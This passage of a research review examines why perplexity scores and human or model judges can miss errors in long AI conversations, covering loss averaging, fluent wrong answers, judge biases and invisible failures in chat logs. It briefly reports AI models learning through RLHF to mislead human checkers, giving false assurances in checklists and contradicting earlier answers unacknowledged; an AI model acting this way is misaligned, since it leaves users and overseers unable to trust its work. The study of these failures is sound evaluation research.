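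These curves come from existing documents. In a chat, much of the context is the model's own writing, including its mistakes. If the transcript gives the subtotal as 700 three times, 700 becomes easy to predict, even though the purchases add up to 750.

### Ten tokens out of a thousand

In this made-up example, the average improves while the answer gets worse. A correct reply has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 carry the answer and 990 are explanation, courtesies and punctuation. Early in a conversation, the model's loss is 0.50 nats on every token. Later, it predicts the 990 ordinary tokens slightly better but the 10 answer tokens much worse.

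| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of 990 ordinary tokens | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Loss on each of 10 answer tokens | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Average loss | 0.50 | 0.4755 |
| Perplexity | 1.65 | 1.61 |

The late average is (990 × 0.45 + 10 × 3.00) / 1,000 = 0.4755, so by this measure the text has improved. But a loss of 0.50 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 61 percent, while a loss of 3.00 means about 5 percent. A model that always writes the most likely token would have got the answer right early on, and would now almost certainly write something else.

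The loss on each answer token could rise to 5.45 nats, a probability of about 0.4 percent, before the average loss returned to 0.50. When one token in 100 matters, a small decrease in loss on each of the other 99 can hide an increase up to 99 times as large on that token. Scoring only the 10 answer tokens would make the problem obvious, since their perplexity rises from 1.65 to about 20.

This example assumes that a correct reply is available to score, but in a real conversation there is usually only the reply the model wrote. If that reply contains a wrong answer, the model still gave its tokens a high probability, so they may also have a low loss and the average could fall even further. A fall therefore doesn't show that the answer is right. A rise in uncertainty can still be a warning, since ERGO's resets responded to such rises and were somewhat useful.

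### Books, cats and a short memory

Developers who extended context windows in 2023 often used low perplexity as evidence that their models could handle long texts. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on three models with context windows of at least 100,000 tokens. They measured each model's average loss on 76,000-token stretches of 50 books. They also gave each model a list of 3,200 people and their cats' names, then asked for the name of one person's cat.

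| Model | Average loss on books | Perplexity | Correct cat names |
|---|---|---|---|
| YARN-7B | 1.878 | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| LongLoRA-7B | 2.002 | 7.4 | 48.5% |
| Yi-6B | 2.069 | 7.9 | 38.0% |

Hu and colleagues label the first column perplexity, but their formula leaves out the exponential, so the second column adds it. YARN predicted the books best but was by far the worst at the cat-finding task. LongLoRA did best on that task, on questions about stories and on meeting summaries.

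They suspected that most tokens are predictable from the text just before them. To check, they ran LLaMA2-7B on the same books with only the previous 4,000 tokens as context. Its loss was 1.935, lower than the losses of LongLoRA and Yi, which had up to 76,000 tokens of context. The calculation slightly favors LLaMA2 because the other models started each stretch with no context, but the advantage is probably small, since only about 5 percent of the tokens in a stretch had fewer than 4,000 before them.

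Hu and colleagues tested three models, too few to establish their conclusion that perplexity and long-text ability are unrelated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a later experiment that extended one base model, LLaMA2-7B, in several ways. The versions with lower perplexity on long reports also tended to do better on long-context tasks, including Needle in a Haystack. Perplexity can therefore be a reasonable way to choose between closely related models, but a poor way to compare models from different families.

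### Scoring the tokens that need the context

Fang and colleagues (2025) blamed the averaging and proposed a different score, LongPPL. It compares how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one, then gives more weight to the tokens that depend on distant text. In the furniture conversation, the subtotal would count much more than "comfortably within your limit". *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* reports a robust correlation between this kind of score and results on long-context tasks.

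Ordinary perplexity sometimes predicts results better than LongPPL. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared styles of step-by-step reasoning with Gemma-3 4B, a small open model. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the results, while two versions of LongPPL had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62. The reasoning was short, so there was little distant text for LongPPL to pick out. LongPPL is better suited to a chat in which the answer depends on something from 30 turns ago than to one in which the model has just made an arithmetic error.

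*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can miss an error. The proof concerns a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones and always writes the more likely digit. If the model confidently copies one string correctly at every length, then at any sufficiently great length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. If it is certain about the first string, its log-perplexity on the second approaches zero as the strings get longer.

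The proof relies on a result about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Under common assumptions about how they encode word order, two long inputs that differ very slightly produce almost the same output. Suppose a model is copying a row of zeros that ends in a single 1, and it gives 0 a probability of 99 percent at every position. It writes 0 where the 1 should be, and its loss on that digit is 4.6 nats. In a row of 10 digits, this error raises the average loss to 0.47. In a row of 1,000, the average is 0.015, close to the 0.010 for a correct copy of all zeros.

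Veličković and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 4B and on a small transformer trained to copy. As the strings got longer, the chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply while the two perplexities got closer. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line too soon. The proof shows that such errors must exist but doesn't show that they are common. However, the task is similar to Chroma's word-copying test, in which real models occasionally misplaced a word.

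Averaging isn't the only problem. Veličković and colleagues also consider a model that makes a single yes-or-no choice each time, always with the same confidence c. If a is the share of choices it gets right, then:

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Suppose a model is right 85 percent of the time but always 99 percent confident. Its average loss is 0.70. If it becomes right only 75 percent of the time but also only 75 percent confident, its average loss falls to 0.56. The loss improves because the model is no longer overconfident, even though it makes more mistakes. Every token here is an answer, so weighting the tokens differently would not help.

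This is probably not what usually happens in long conversations, because it would require the model to become appropriately less sure of itself. In Şenol's 100-turn conversations, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers agreed with each other far more often than they were right, which suggests the model was overconfident.

### Lower loss and more capable models

There is still a strong case for using perplexity to measure progress between models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes that case and proposes perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI scored 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. A base model has been pretrained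 to predict text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. The newer models generally predict the code better, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well the scores still match perceived performance in real use.

The match is loose, though. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, mostly through later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, chief science officer Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers.

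*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on a general index of capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open models with the same base-model perplexity still improve 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall.

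This matters for long conversations because some of the most effective remedies also come from later training. Llama-3.1-8B became much better at sharded tasks after learning to wait for the full request, and a base model's loss would not show that kind of improvement.

### Different models, or different turns

Pachocki's comparison tests different models on the same code. The code is new to every model, so a lower loss suggests that the model has learned more about how code works. Comparing turn 5 with turn 50 involves only one model, but the text and context change, so a lower loss at turn 50 may mean only that the reply resembles the previous 49.

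Lower loss can go with better answers between models but with worse answers within a conversation. Suppose an older and a newer model go through the same long conversation. At every turn, the newer model has a lower loss and gives more correct answers. But as the conversation goes on, both models' losses fall and both make more mistakes.

None of these studies measured loss and accuracy turn by turn in the same conversations, so they show that the two can diverge but not how often they do. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same question at turn 5 and turn 50 and measuring the model's loss on the same correct reply both times, separating the answer tokens from the rest. If the average loss fell while the loss on the answer tokens rose, better prediction of the surrounding text would be masking a real decline in predicting the answer.

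## How people and model judges rate fluent wrong answers

A person or model judge asked whether advice is correct should detect a wrong subtotal, which perplexity isn't designed to measure. Fluency masks the error if judges accept the same wrong answer more often when it reads well. Few experiments test exactly this, and most that come close use single answers rather than long conversations.

### Irrelevant facts about the Earth's orbit

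In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten model judges whether other models' answers were right. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with its step-by-step reasoning. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B got 23.2 percent right. When the same model acted as judge, it accepted about half of the wrong answers when it saw them alone and 86 percent when it also saw the reasoning.

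Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge, instead accepted fewer wrong answers when given the reasoning (8 percent, down from 29), but it also rejected more right ones (44 percent, up from 9). When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all the judges, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

Showing the reasoning adds content as well as fluency, so Tu and colleagues tested fluency separately by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The table shows the percentage of answers that four of the judges accepted. In the sample, 44.8 percent of the answers were right.

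| Judge | Answer alone | With reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The interruptions made nearly every judge reject more answers, especially when the interruptions came first. The researchers conclude that the natural fluency of reasoning helps mislead judges. But rejecting more answers didn't always make a judge more accurate. DeepSeek accepted 1 percent of the answers even though almost 45 percent were right, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones.

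The inserted sentences are grammatical, but they break the connection between steps, and a sensible reader might take a stray fact about the Earth's orbit as a sign that the model was confused. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judges treat coherent reasoning as a sign of a correct answer, but weaker evidence about the effect of polish alone. The judges also had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to mislead.

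### Full marks for the wrong diagnosis

Judges who are given the right answer should be less influenced by the prose. *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT, a medical model, on diagnosing 40 rare cases, each presented in five versions with progressively less information. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the outputs from 0 to 1 on seven qualities. With the least information, the score for diagnostic precision fell to 0.453, while GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.881 for communication. These medically trained raters could evidently recognize good writing without assuming that the diagnosis was right.

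The researchers then gave four model judges 142 outputs that the experts had marked as failures. The judges also received the full case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9 percent of the failures, a small DeepSeek model 56.7 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 88.7 percent. HuatuoGPT passed all 138 for which it gave a valid score. In one case, the model's reasoning contained signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along. The judges gave this output 1.00, although the experts had given it 0.

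Ajmal and colleagues blame a bias toward fluent writing, but the judges may instead have given credit for correct diagnoses mentioned in the reasoning, which they might do even if the writing were clumsy. When GPT-4o-mini's diagnosis was wrong, its reasoning still mentioned the correct one 68.6 percent of the time. The team didn't compare polished and clumsy versions of the same wrong diagnosis, so the results can't separate these explanations. HuatuoGPT approved everything it judged, which also suggests that it would pass almost any answer. The judges were all small models, and stronger ones might do much better. Still, it is worrying that the judges approved wrong diagnoses even with the correct one in the prompt.

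### Confident answers and human readers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers in more and less assertive tones and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in the more assertive answers. This is close to a direct test of whether fluent prose masks errors, although assertiveness is only one part of style and the answers differed in more than tone.

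*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines a related effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. Participants had a few minutes to check answers to reading questions or programming problems. RLHF didn't make the models better at these tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percent for reading and 18.3 percent for programming.

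Fluency can't explain all of that increase, because some of the programs became less readable after training while passing more of the simple tests that people tried on them. The models had learned to produce work whose faults were harder to find, which is a broader problem than smooth prose. Both experiments used older models, and neither examined whether a reader's judgment changes over a long conversation.

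Style also affects public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated how much of each model's success came from length and formatting. In simplified form, their calculation was:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + βd)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in style between their answers, and β is the effect of that difference on voters. If the two models are equally strong and βd is 0.5, style raises model A's share of the votes from 50 to about 62 percent. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

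Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. This suggests that voters had rewarded style to some extent, but it doesn't show that style had hidden any errors, because people voted for the answer they preferred, whether or not it was correct. A longer answer may also contain something useful, and adjusting for length removes some of the credit for it.

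### When models judge their own work

A model judge may also favor answers that resemble its own. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work on tasks drawn from Epoch's research. The models may have preferred a familiar style, or they may have failed to recognize good work on tasks they didn't know how to do well themselves.

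*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models understand long dialogues, found no clear preference among judges for models from their own family. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each model's ability, judges scored those models only 0.4 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The judges scored many separate items instead of choosing the better piece of work, so their taste could influence the result less. The test compared models with each other and not with people, so it doesn't contradict Epoch's finding.

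### Judges with more to read

Judges can also miss errors because they have too much to read. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave four open judges a question, some source text and two possible answers. Most did well when the text had fewer than 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all of them scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored zero on one type of task, probably because it had stopped giving usable verdicts. The researchers found that judges often ignored the required format when the input was long.

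Newer judges handle long inputs much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used comparisons from the same benchmark, with inputs from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Its figures imply that GPT-5.6 chose correctly about 82 percent of the time when it reasoned first and 81 percent when it didn't. Kev-4B, a small model built to make decisions, chose correctly 62.5 percent of the time. The improvement is hard to measure exactly because the mix of tasks differs from the 2025 experiment and only 17 comparisons were at the longest length. But a strong judge clearly no longer fails as soon as the input reaches 4,000 tokens.

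In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on reports, stories and other texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. In three of the six sets of texts, judges generally did worse on the longer ones. The other three showed no steady decline, and some judges did better on longer creative writing. The type of checking required seems to affect judges' performance at least as much as the length of the text.

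One of their examples does look like masking. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. The well-organized reply ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered a lot of general background, but only a few sentences dealt with the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge apparently scored wide coverage as if it were an answer to the question. This is only one case, though, and the reply's length, structure and content could all have contributed to the higher score.

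### One flaw in a conversation

In a conversation, a reply may look fine until the judge compares it with something said earlier. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RankJudge* with pairs of conversations based on the same source documents. One conversation in each pair had a single planted flaw, such as contradicting an earlier reply or forgetting an instruction. The flawed turn had to match the others in tone and length, so judges could not identify it by either. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw.

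The 21 judges' ratings varied widely, from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the rating formula, if gpt-oss-20b had a 1 percent chance of getting a particular pair right, Gemini would have about a 91 percent chance. Weak judges often called the flaw "evasion", whatever it was. Saying that "model judges" can or can't find contradictions is therefore not very informative without naming the judge.

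Claude Opus 4.7 was a weaker judge than the older Opus 4.6, even when its instructions included hints about the categories, rules for deciding or requests for more careful reasoning. The researchers suspect that the newer model chose to reason too little before giving its verdict.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked higher as judges when they had written the conversations themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own conversations and seventh on Opus's, while Opus ranked third on its own and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The paper calls this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a judge's liking for its own prose wouldn't help it choose between them. Perhaps a model finds it easier to spot the kinds of flaws it plants itself.

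*RankJudge* shows that strong judges can often find a well-written flaw in a conversation. Its main experiments don't vary the number of turns, and it doesn't include a clumsily written version of each flaw for comparison.

### A fault filed under "brand voice"

A company can also miss an error even after its judge has noticed it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders in conversations with five to nine user messages. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, but the automatic quality check did not fail any of them. The defects included mistakes about what was in the cart and whether the customer had confirmed the order, which often can't be detected from a single reply.

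This evidence that model judges miss errors spanning several turns is weaker than it looks. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice". The only other categories on its form were intent and personalization. The quality check did not use the form, and failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

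Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that most of the failure came from the surrounding system. They sorted the notes by keyword, so the counts don't show how many notes were correct. Human review was also imperfect. When two people independently checked 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged.

The research proposals in Kruthof's study give better evidence that a model judge can underestimate a decline. People rated how well the proposals kept to the limits on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings were 1.11 points lower after six turns of pressure than after a single message. The model judge's ratings of the same proposals were only 0.42 points lower. People found violations in 30 of all the proposals they rated, and the judge gave a clearly failing score to only 5 of those 30.

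The length of the transcript is probably not the main reason. A judge that saw only the original limits and the final proposal largely agreed with one that saw the whole conversation. The proposals written under pressure were more elaborate, averaging 14.6 elements of method compared with 9.7, so they may have been harder to check. Kruthof had also removed the model's closing checklist from the copies that people read. If the judge saw the checklist, its false assurances may have made the judge more lenient.

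### Asking a narrower question

Model judges agree with human raters much more often when someone has already worked out what the judges need to check. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested models on conversations of up to ten turns. In one, the user mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. When judges read the raw conversation and decided whether the final reply was good, they agreed with human raters 36 percent of the time. When they instead answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether any of the recipes contained nuts, agreement rose to 93 percent.

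The narrower question removes most of the difficulty of a long conversation, because a person has already found the allergy and realized that it matters. The judge only has to read the last reply. The method works very well for a fixed test, but a company can't write such a question by hand for every reply its chatbot sends.

Agreement was also high in other tests with specific criteria. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, six judges agreed with human graders with a kappa between 0.77 and 0.87, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found at least 95 percent agreement on both the first and the revised versions of research reports, but it checked only criteria that the judge had marked as met in the first version and broken in the revision. The result shows that the breaks the judge reported were usually real,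 but it doesn't show how many the judge missed.

High agreement can be misleading when most items pass. Software could check 104 of Kruthof's 234 limits, and it agreed with a model judge on 96.3 percent of the values compared. Yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16, because two graders who passed nearly everything would agree about 95.6 percent of the time by chance. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) similarly warns that a high overall score can hide that a judge is weak at spotting broken or partly met rules, which are the cases that matter most here.

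Scoring criteria and reference answers don't always help judges assess longer work. In tests by Chen, Dong and colleagues, a reference answer raised judges' average accuracy from 55 to 82 percent when they checked a final answer. Scoring criteria raised it from 55 to 71 percent on one set of research reports, but lowered it on medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys. Judges given both did slightly worse on average than judges given only the reference answer.

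Adding more judges is a less promising remedy. The three judges in *Hy-MultiTurn* agreed on 94.1 percent of their decisions, but they could still be wrong when they agreed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting has limited benefit because judges tend to make the same errors. If all three accept a wrong answer because its explanation is polished, the majority vote will also be wrong.

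Style doesn't affect a solver like the one in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, but a solver needs the rules and the answer in a form that software can check. That would be easy to provide for the chair, but much of what matters in advice about a job offer or a medical symptom can't be reduced to such rules.

### From single answers to turn 50

The evidence that fluent prose hides errors comes mainly from single answers, while studies of conversations mostly test whether judges find faults at all. None of these studies tested a polished and a clumsy version of the same faulty reply at both turn 5 and turn 50. That experiment could show whether good prose hides an error better late in a conversation. To separate the effect of the transcript from that of the reply, the fault would have to be equally serious at both turns, and some judges would need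 to see only the reply and the relevant facts.

Even studies that score long conversations may not have tested their judges on them. *SEQUOR* tested its judges on single answers, with one rule at a time, then used one to grade 50-turn conversations. Since the judge checks each rule separately, the length of the transcript may not matter much. But a reply at turn 50 might break a rule less obviously than an answer written to break it on purpose, and the test didn't cover these less obvious violations.

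The effect on people is even less certain. A human rater usually sees a finished answer and knows that it may contain errors. Someone at turn 50 of a conversation may have found most of the earlier replies useful and stopped checking. Their trust could make a fluent mistake more persuasive than it would be in a single answer, or catching a mistake at turn 10 could have made them more careful. None of these experiments measured how a reader's trust changes during a conversation.

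## What logs of real conversations show

Logs of real conversations show more reliably than rating experiments whether users react when something goes wrong. Two studies from 2026 found that users object to a larger share of failures in longer conversations, although much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. If smooth prose hid errors better as a conversation went on, that share should be smaller in longer conversations.

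### Failures without a complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied English conversations from WildChat, an archive of over a million chats with ChatGPT. Users let the archive's creators publish their conversations without names in exchange for free access. Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible if the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong.

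They released the study in March 2026 and revised it in May, with a different sample and method.

| | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 168,563 | 100,000 |
| Conversations with a failure | 18% | 63% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 78% | 79% |
| The same share, in multi-turn conversations only | 55% | 50% |

The failure rate probably rose mainly because the definition changed. The March version counted a conversation as a failure only if ChatGPT didn't accomplish what the user had asked for. The later method counts any sign of failure, which could include a 100-word summary for someone who wanted 50 words. The invisible share hardly changed, so it depends much less on the definition.

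The researchers sort invisible failures into eight types, three of which are close to the failures of reasoning integrity:

- The confidence trap: the model gives wrong information with unwarranted certainty, and the user accepts it.
- The drift: the conversation loses its connection to the user's original goal, gradually or all at once.
- The contradiction unravel: the model contradicts one of its earlier statements without acknowledging the change.

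In the March version, the drift was the most common type of failure and the confidence trap came second. Each was more common than all the visible failures together. Despite the name, the number of drifts doesn't measure decline over turns, because 63.5 percent of the sampled conversations had only one user message and the label also covers a single reply that answers a slightly different question or adds material nobody asked for.

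In one conversation, a user asks which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT names Baltimore. The user asks for figures, and it gives 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. When the user then asks which city had the most homicides, it answers Chicago and doesn't mention its first answer. Potts and Sudhof classify this as both a confidence trap and a contradiction unravel.

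Every reply in that exchange reads well, and the user never complains. But the question about Chicago looks like a check on the first answer, and by the end the user has the figures needed to see that that answer was wrong. Users can therefore notice a failure without leaving any sign of it in the log, so the 79 percent does not measure how often fluent prose fooled people.

### Models as annotators

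Nobody could read this many conversations, so language models labelled them. For the March version, the researchers adjusted Claude Sonnet's instructions using 60 conversations they had reviewed themselves. Each researcher then read 100 conversations alongside Sonnet's labels and judged the labels to be good. This is a fairly weak check, because it is easy to agree with an explanation of what went wrong when you see it alongside the conversation.

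In the later method, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately record signs of trouble. Opus then uses these records to decide whether a conversation contains a failure, whether the failure is visible, and which types of failure apply. Agreement on drift, the type that sounds most relevant to long conversations, was weak, with a kappa of 0.32, so its counts are among the less reliable.

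Labelling mistakes could make the invisible share too low or too high. The annotator can more easily miss an error when no user complaint points to it, and model judges sometimes accept polished wrong answers, which would make the share too low. False alarms would have the opposite effect, because a user has no reason to complain when nothing went wrong, and the conversation then counts as an invisible failure. Opus reviewed 1,038 failures from the March version and found 95 percent of them real or plausible, so false alarms may be uncommon, unless Opus makes the same mistakes as Sonnet.

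### Newer models on single questions

The archive's conversations are old, and most in the March version came from GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof had Opus judge whether the failures would persist in a much more capable model. Opus judged that 94 percent probably or definitely would, because it attributed most of them to ChatGPT's behavior rather than to a lack of ability. In 79 percent of the failures, ChatGPT wrote a fluent answer instead of asking about something unclear or missing, much as models did in the sharded conversations.

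For the May version, the researchers tested newer models on single-turn conversations. The failure rate fell by more than three-quarters, from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that 94 percent of failures would persist.

Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that follows almost automatically from the study's definition, which counts a failure as visible only if the user reacts to it. A conversation with a single user message can't include a reaction to the reply. The rerun also covers no multi-turn conversations, so it can't show whether newer models still lose track of things after 20 turns.

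### More turns, more chances to object

Users' lack of any chance to react in single-turn conversations also explains much of the drop from 79 percent of failures being invisible overall to 50 percent in multi-turn conversations. If every single-turn failure is invisible and half of the multi-turn failures are, the overall figure will be 79 percent when single-turn conversations account for 58 percent of all failures. The percentage can therefore fall without users getting any better at spotting errors.

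The same effect continues in longer conversations, because no user message follows the last reply. A user can object to one of the two replies in a two-turn conversation and to 19 of the 20 in a 20-turn conversation. A larger share of longer conversations would therefore contain a complaint even if users were equally alert at every turn.

Still, these results count against the idea that fluent prose usually keeps people from noticing errors in a long conversation. When users did write again, they overtly reacted to about half of the failures. Neither study measured whether masking grows stronger as a conversation continues. To do that, researchers would need to record whether the user's next message objects to each faulty reply, and compare early replies with late ones that have equally serious faults.

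### Success falls as visibility rises

*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, April 2026) is a follow-up study that used 1,000 conversations a month from a larger edition of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025, minus a few lost to technical problems. "AI fluency" here means the user's skill at working with AI, not the quality of the prose. The newest model in the archive is GPT-4.1-mini.

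The researchers excluded 4,335 conversations that used a viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney and 1,654 that seemed to come from a bot in a game's group chat. Of the remaining 20,969 conversations, 33 percent had a failure, far below the 63 percent in the May version of the other study. The newer models and the removal of the Midjourney prompt, which seems to have worked badly, probably explain part of the gap.

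Potts and Sudhof then used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed:

- Log-odds of success = 2.087 + 0.111 × skill − 0.236 × turns − 0.517 × complexity − 0.005 × behaviors
- Log-odds that a failure is visible = −2.376 + 0.691 × skill + 0.131 × turns − 0.463 × complexity + 0.071 × behaviors

Skill runs from 1 to 4 and task complexity from 1 to 5. "Behaviors" is the number of skilled habits the user shows, such as refining a request. Success means the annotators found no sign of failure anywhere in the conversation. The regression also controls for the subject of the conversation, such as programming or creative writing. Each extra turn multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.236, or 0.79, and the odds that a failure is visible by e^0.131, or 1.14.

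The table shows this calculation for a user with skill 2, a task with complexity 2 and one skilled habit, in an average subject. The last column counts every failure that isn't visible as invisible.

| Turns | Conversations that succeed | Failures that are visible | Conversations with an invisible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 15% | 22% |
| 5 | 52% | 23% | 37% |
| 10 | 25% | 37% | 47% |
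| 20 | 3% | 68% | 31% |

The 15 percent in the first row is probably too high, since a user who sends only one message can't react to the reply. The regression fits a smooth curve to conversations of every length and can't account for this.

As conversations lengthen to ten turns, a smaller share of failures is invisible, but a larger share of conversations contains an invisible failure, because the overall failure rate rises faster than the invisible share falls. A company that relied on complaints would therefore catch a larger fraction of its failures in ten-turn conversations than in single-turn ones, but it would miss failures in twice the share of conversations.

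A conversation counts as a success only if every reply is free of trouble, so the success rate would fall with length even if the quality of replies stayed the same. If each reply had an independent 74 percent chance of being fine, only 5 percent of ten-turn conversations would succeed, well below the 25 percent in the table. The figures are therefore compatible with later replies that are as good as the first, or better.

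### Skilled users and novices

More skilled users met more failures but made more of them visible. The table compares the highest and lowest of the four skill levels.

| | Highest skill | Lowest skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity, 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 22% | 86% |

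The remaining failures had both visible and invisible signs. Skilled users tended to work with the model step by step, questioning and refining its replies. This style appeared in 93 percent of conversations at the highest level and under 1 percent at the lowest. Novices more often accepted the first reply.

The most skilled users had invisible failures less often than novices only if mixed failures are excluded. On that count, about 14 percent of all conversations at the highest skill level had an invisible failure, compared with 21 percent at the lowest. Including mixed failures raises the rate for the most skilled users to about 26 percent and leaves the rate for novices at 21 percent. Skilled users were doing harder tasks, so they may well have avoided many failures that a novice with the same task would have missed.

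Potts and Sudhof advise users to question replies and keep refining them. The advice seems sensible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. One model rated each user's skill from the same conversation that other models checked for failures, and it treated passive acceptance as a sign of low skill. A user who objects to a bad reply therefore looks more skilled and makes the failure visible. In the regression, moving from the lowest skill level to the highest multiplies the odds that a failure is visible by about eight, but the odds of success by only 1.4.

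Whether a failure is visible in the logs also depends on the subject. In the March version of the first study, visible failures were unusually common in software development, where users are often experts and can test the code. A user whose program breaks has good reason to write back, however well the model explained the code, while someone who asks about history or employment law may never find out that the answer was wrong.

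### Why some conversations are long

The length of a conversation in these logs depends partly on how well it went. A user who gets the right answer immediately can stop, while one who gets a wrong answer may spend ten messages trying to correct it. In the death spiral, one of the eight failure types, the user repeats a correction and the model keeps producing much the same reply. The failure causes the extra turns, but a comparison of short and long conversations would make it look as if the turns had caused the failure.

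Harder tasks also take more turns. The regression adjusts for complexity, but a model rated the complexity after reading the whole conversation, and it may have rated some simple tasks as hard because they went badly. Each extra point of complexity also multiplies the odds that a failure is visible by 0.63. This fits the worry that users miss errors in work that is hard to check, but it does not show whether good prose is the reason.

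Users who leave early bias the logs in the opposite direction, making later turns look better. Suppose a chatbot serves 70 of 100 users well and 30 badly, and 20 of the 30 leave before turn 5. The share of users served well rises from 70 percent at turn 1 to 88 percent at turn 5 (70 of the remaining 80), although no conversation has improved.

In WildChat, Huang and colleagues found users who abandoned a conversation and started a new chat. They also quote an online comment that a user gets only three to five good responses before having to start over. The log may record such a user as two short conversations, neither of which looks like a failure in a long one. Potts and Sudhof have a failure type, the walkaway, for users who leave with their problem unsolved, but the annotator has to infer it from the user's silence, and users who got what they needed also leave without saying anything.

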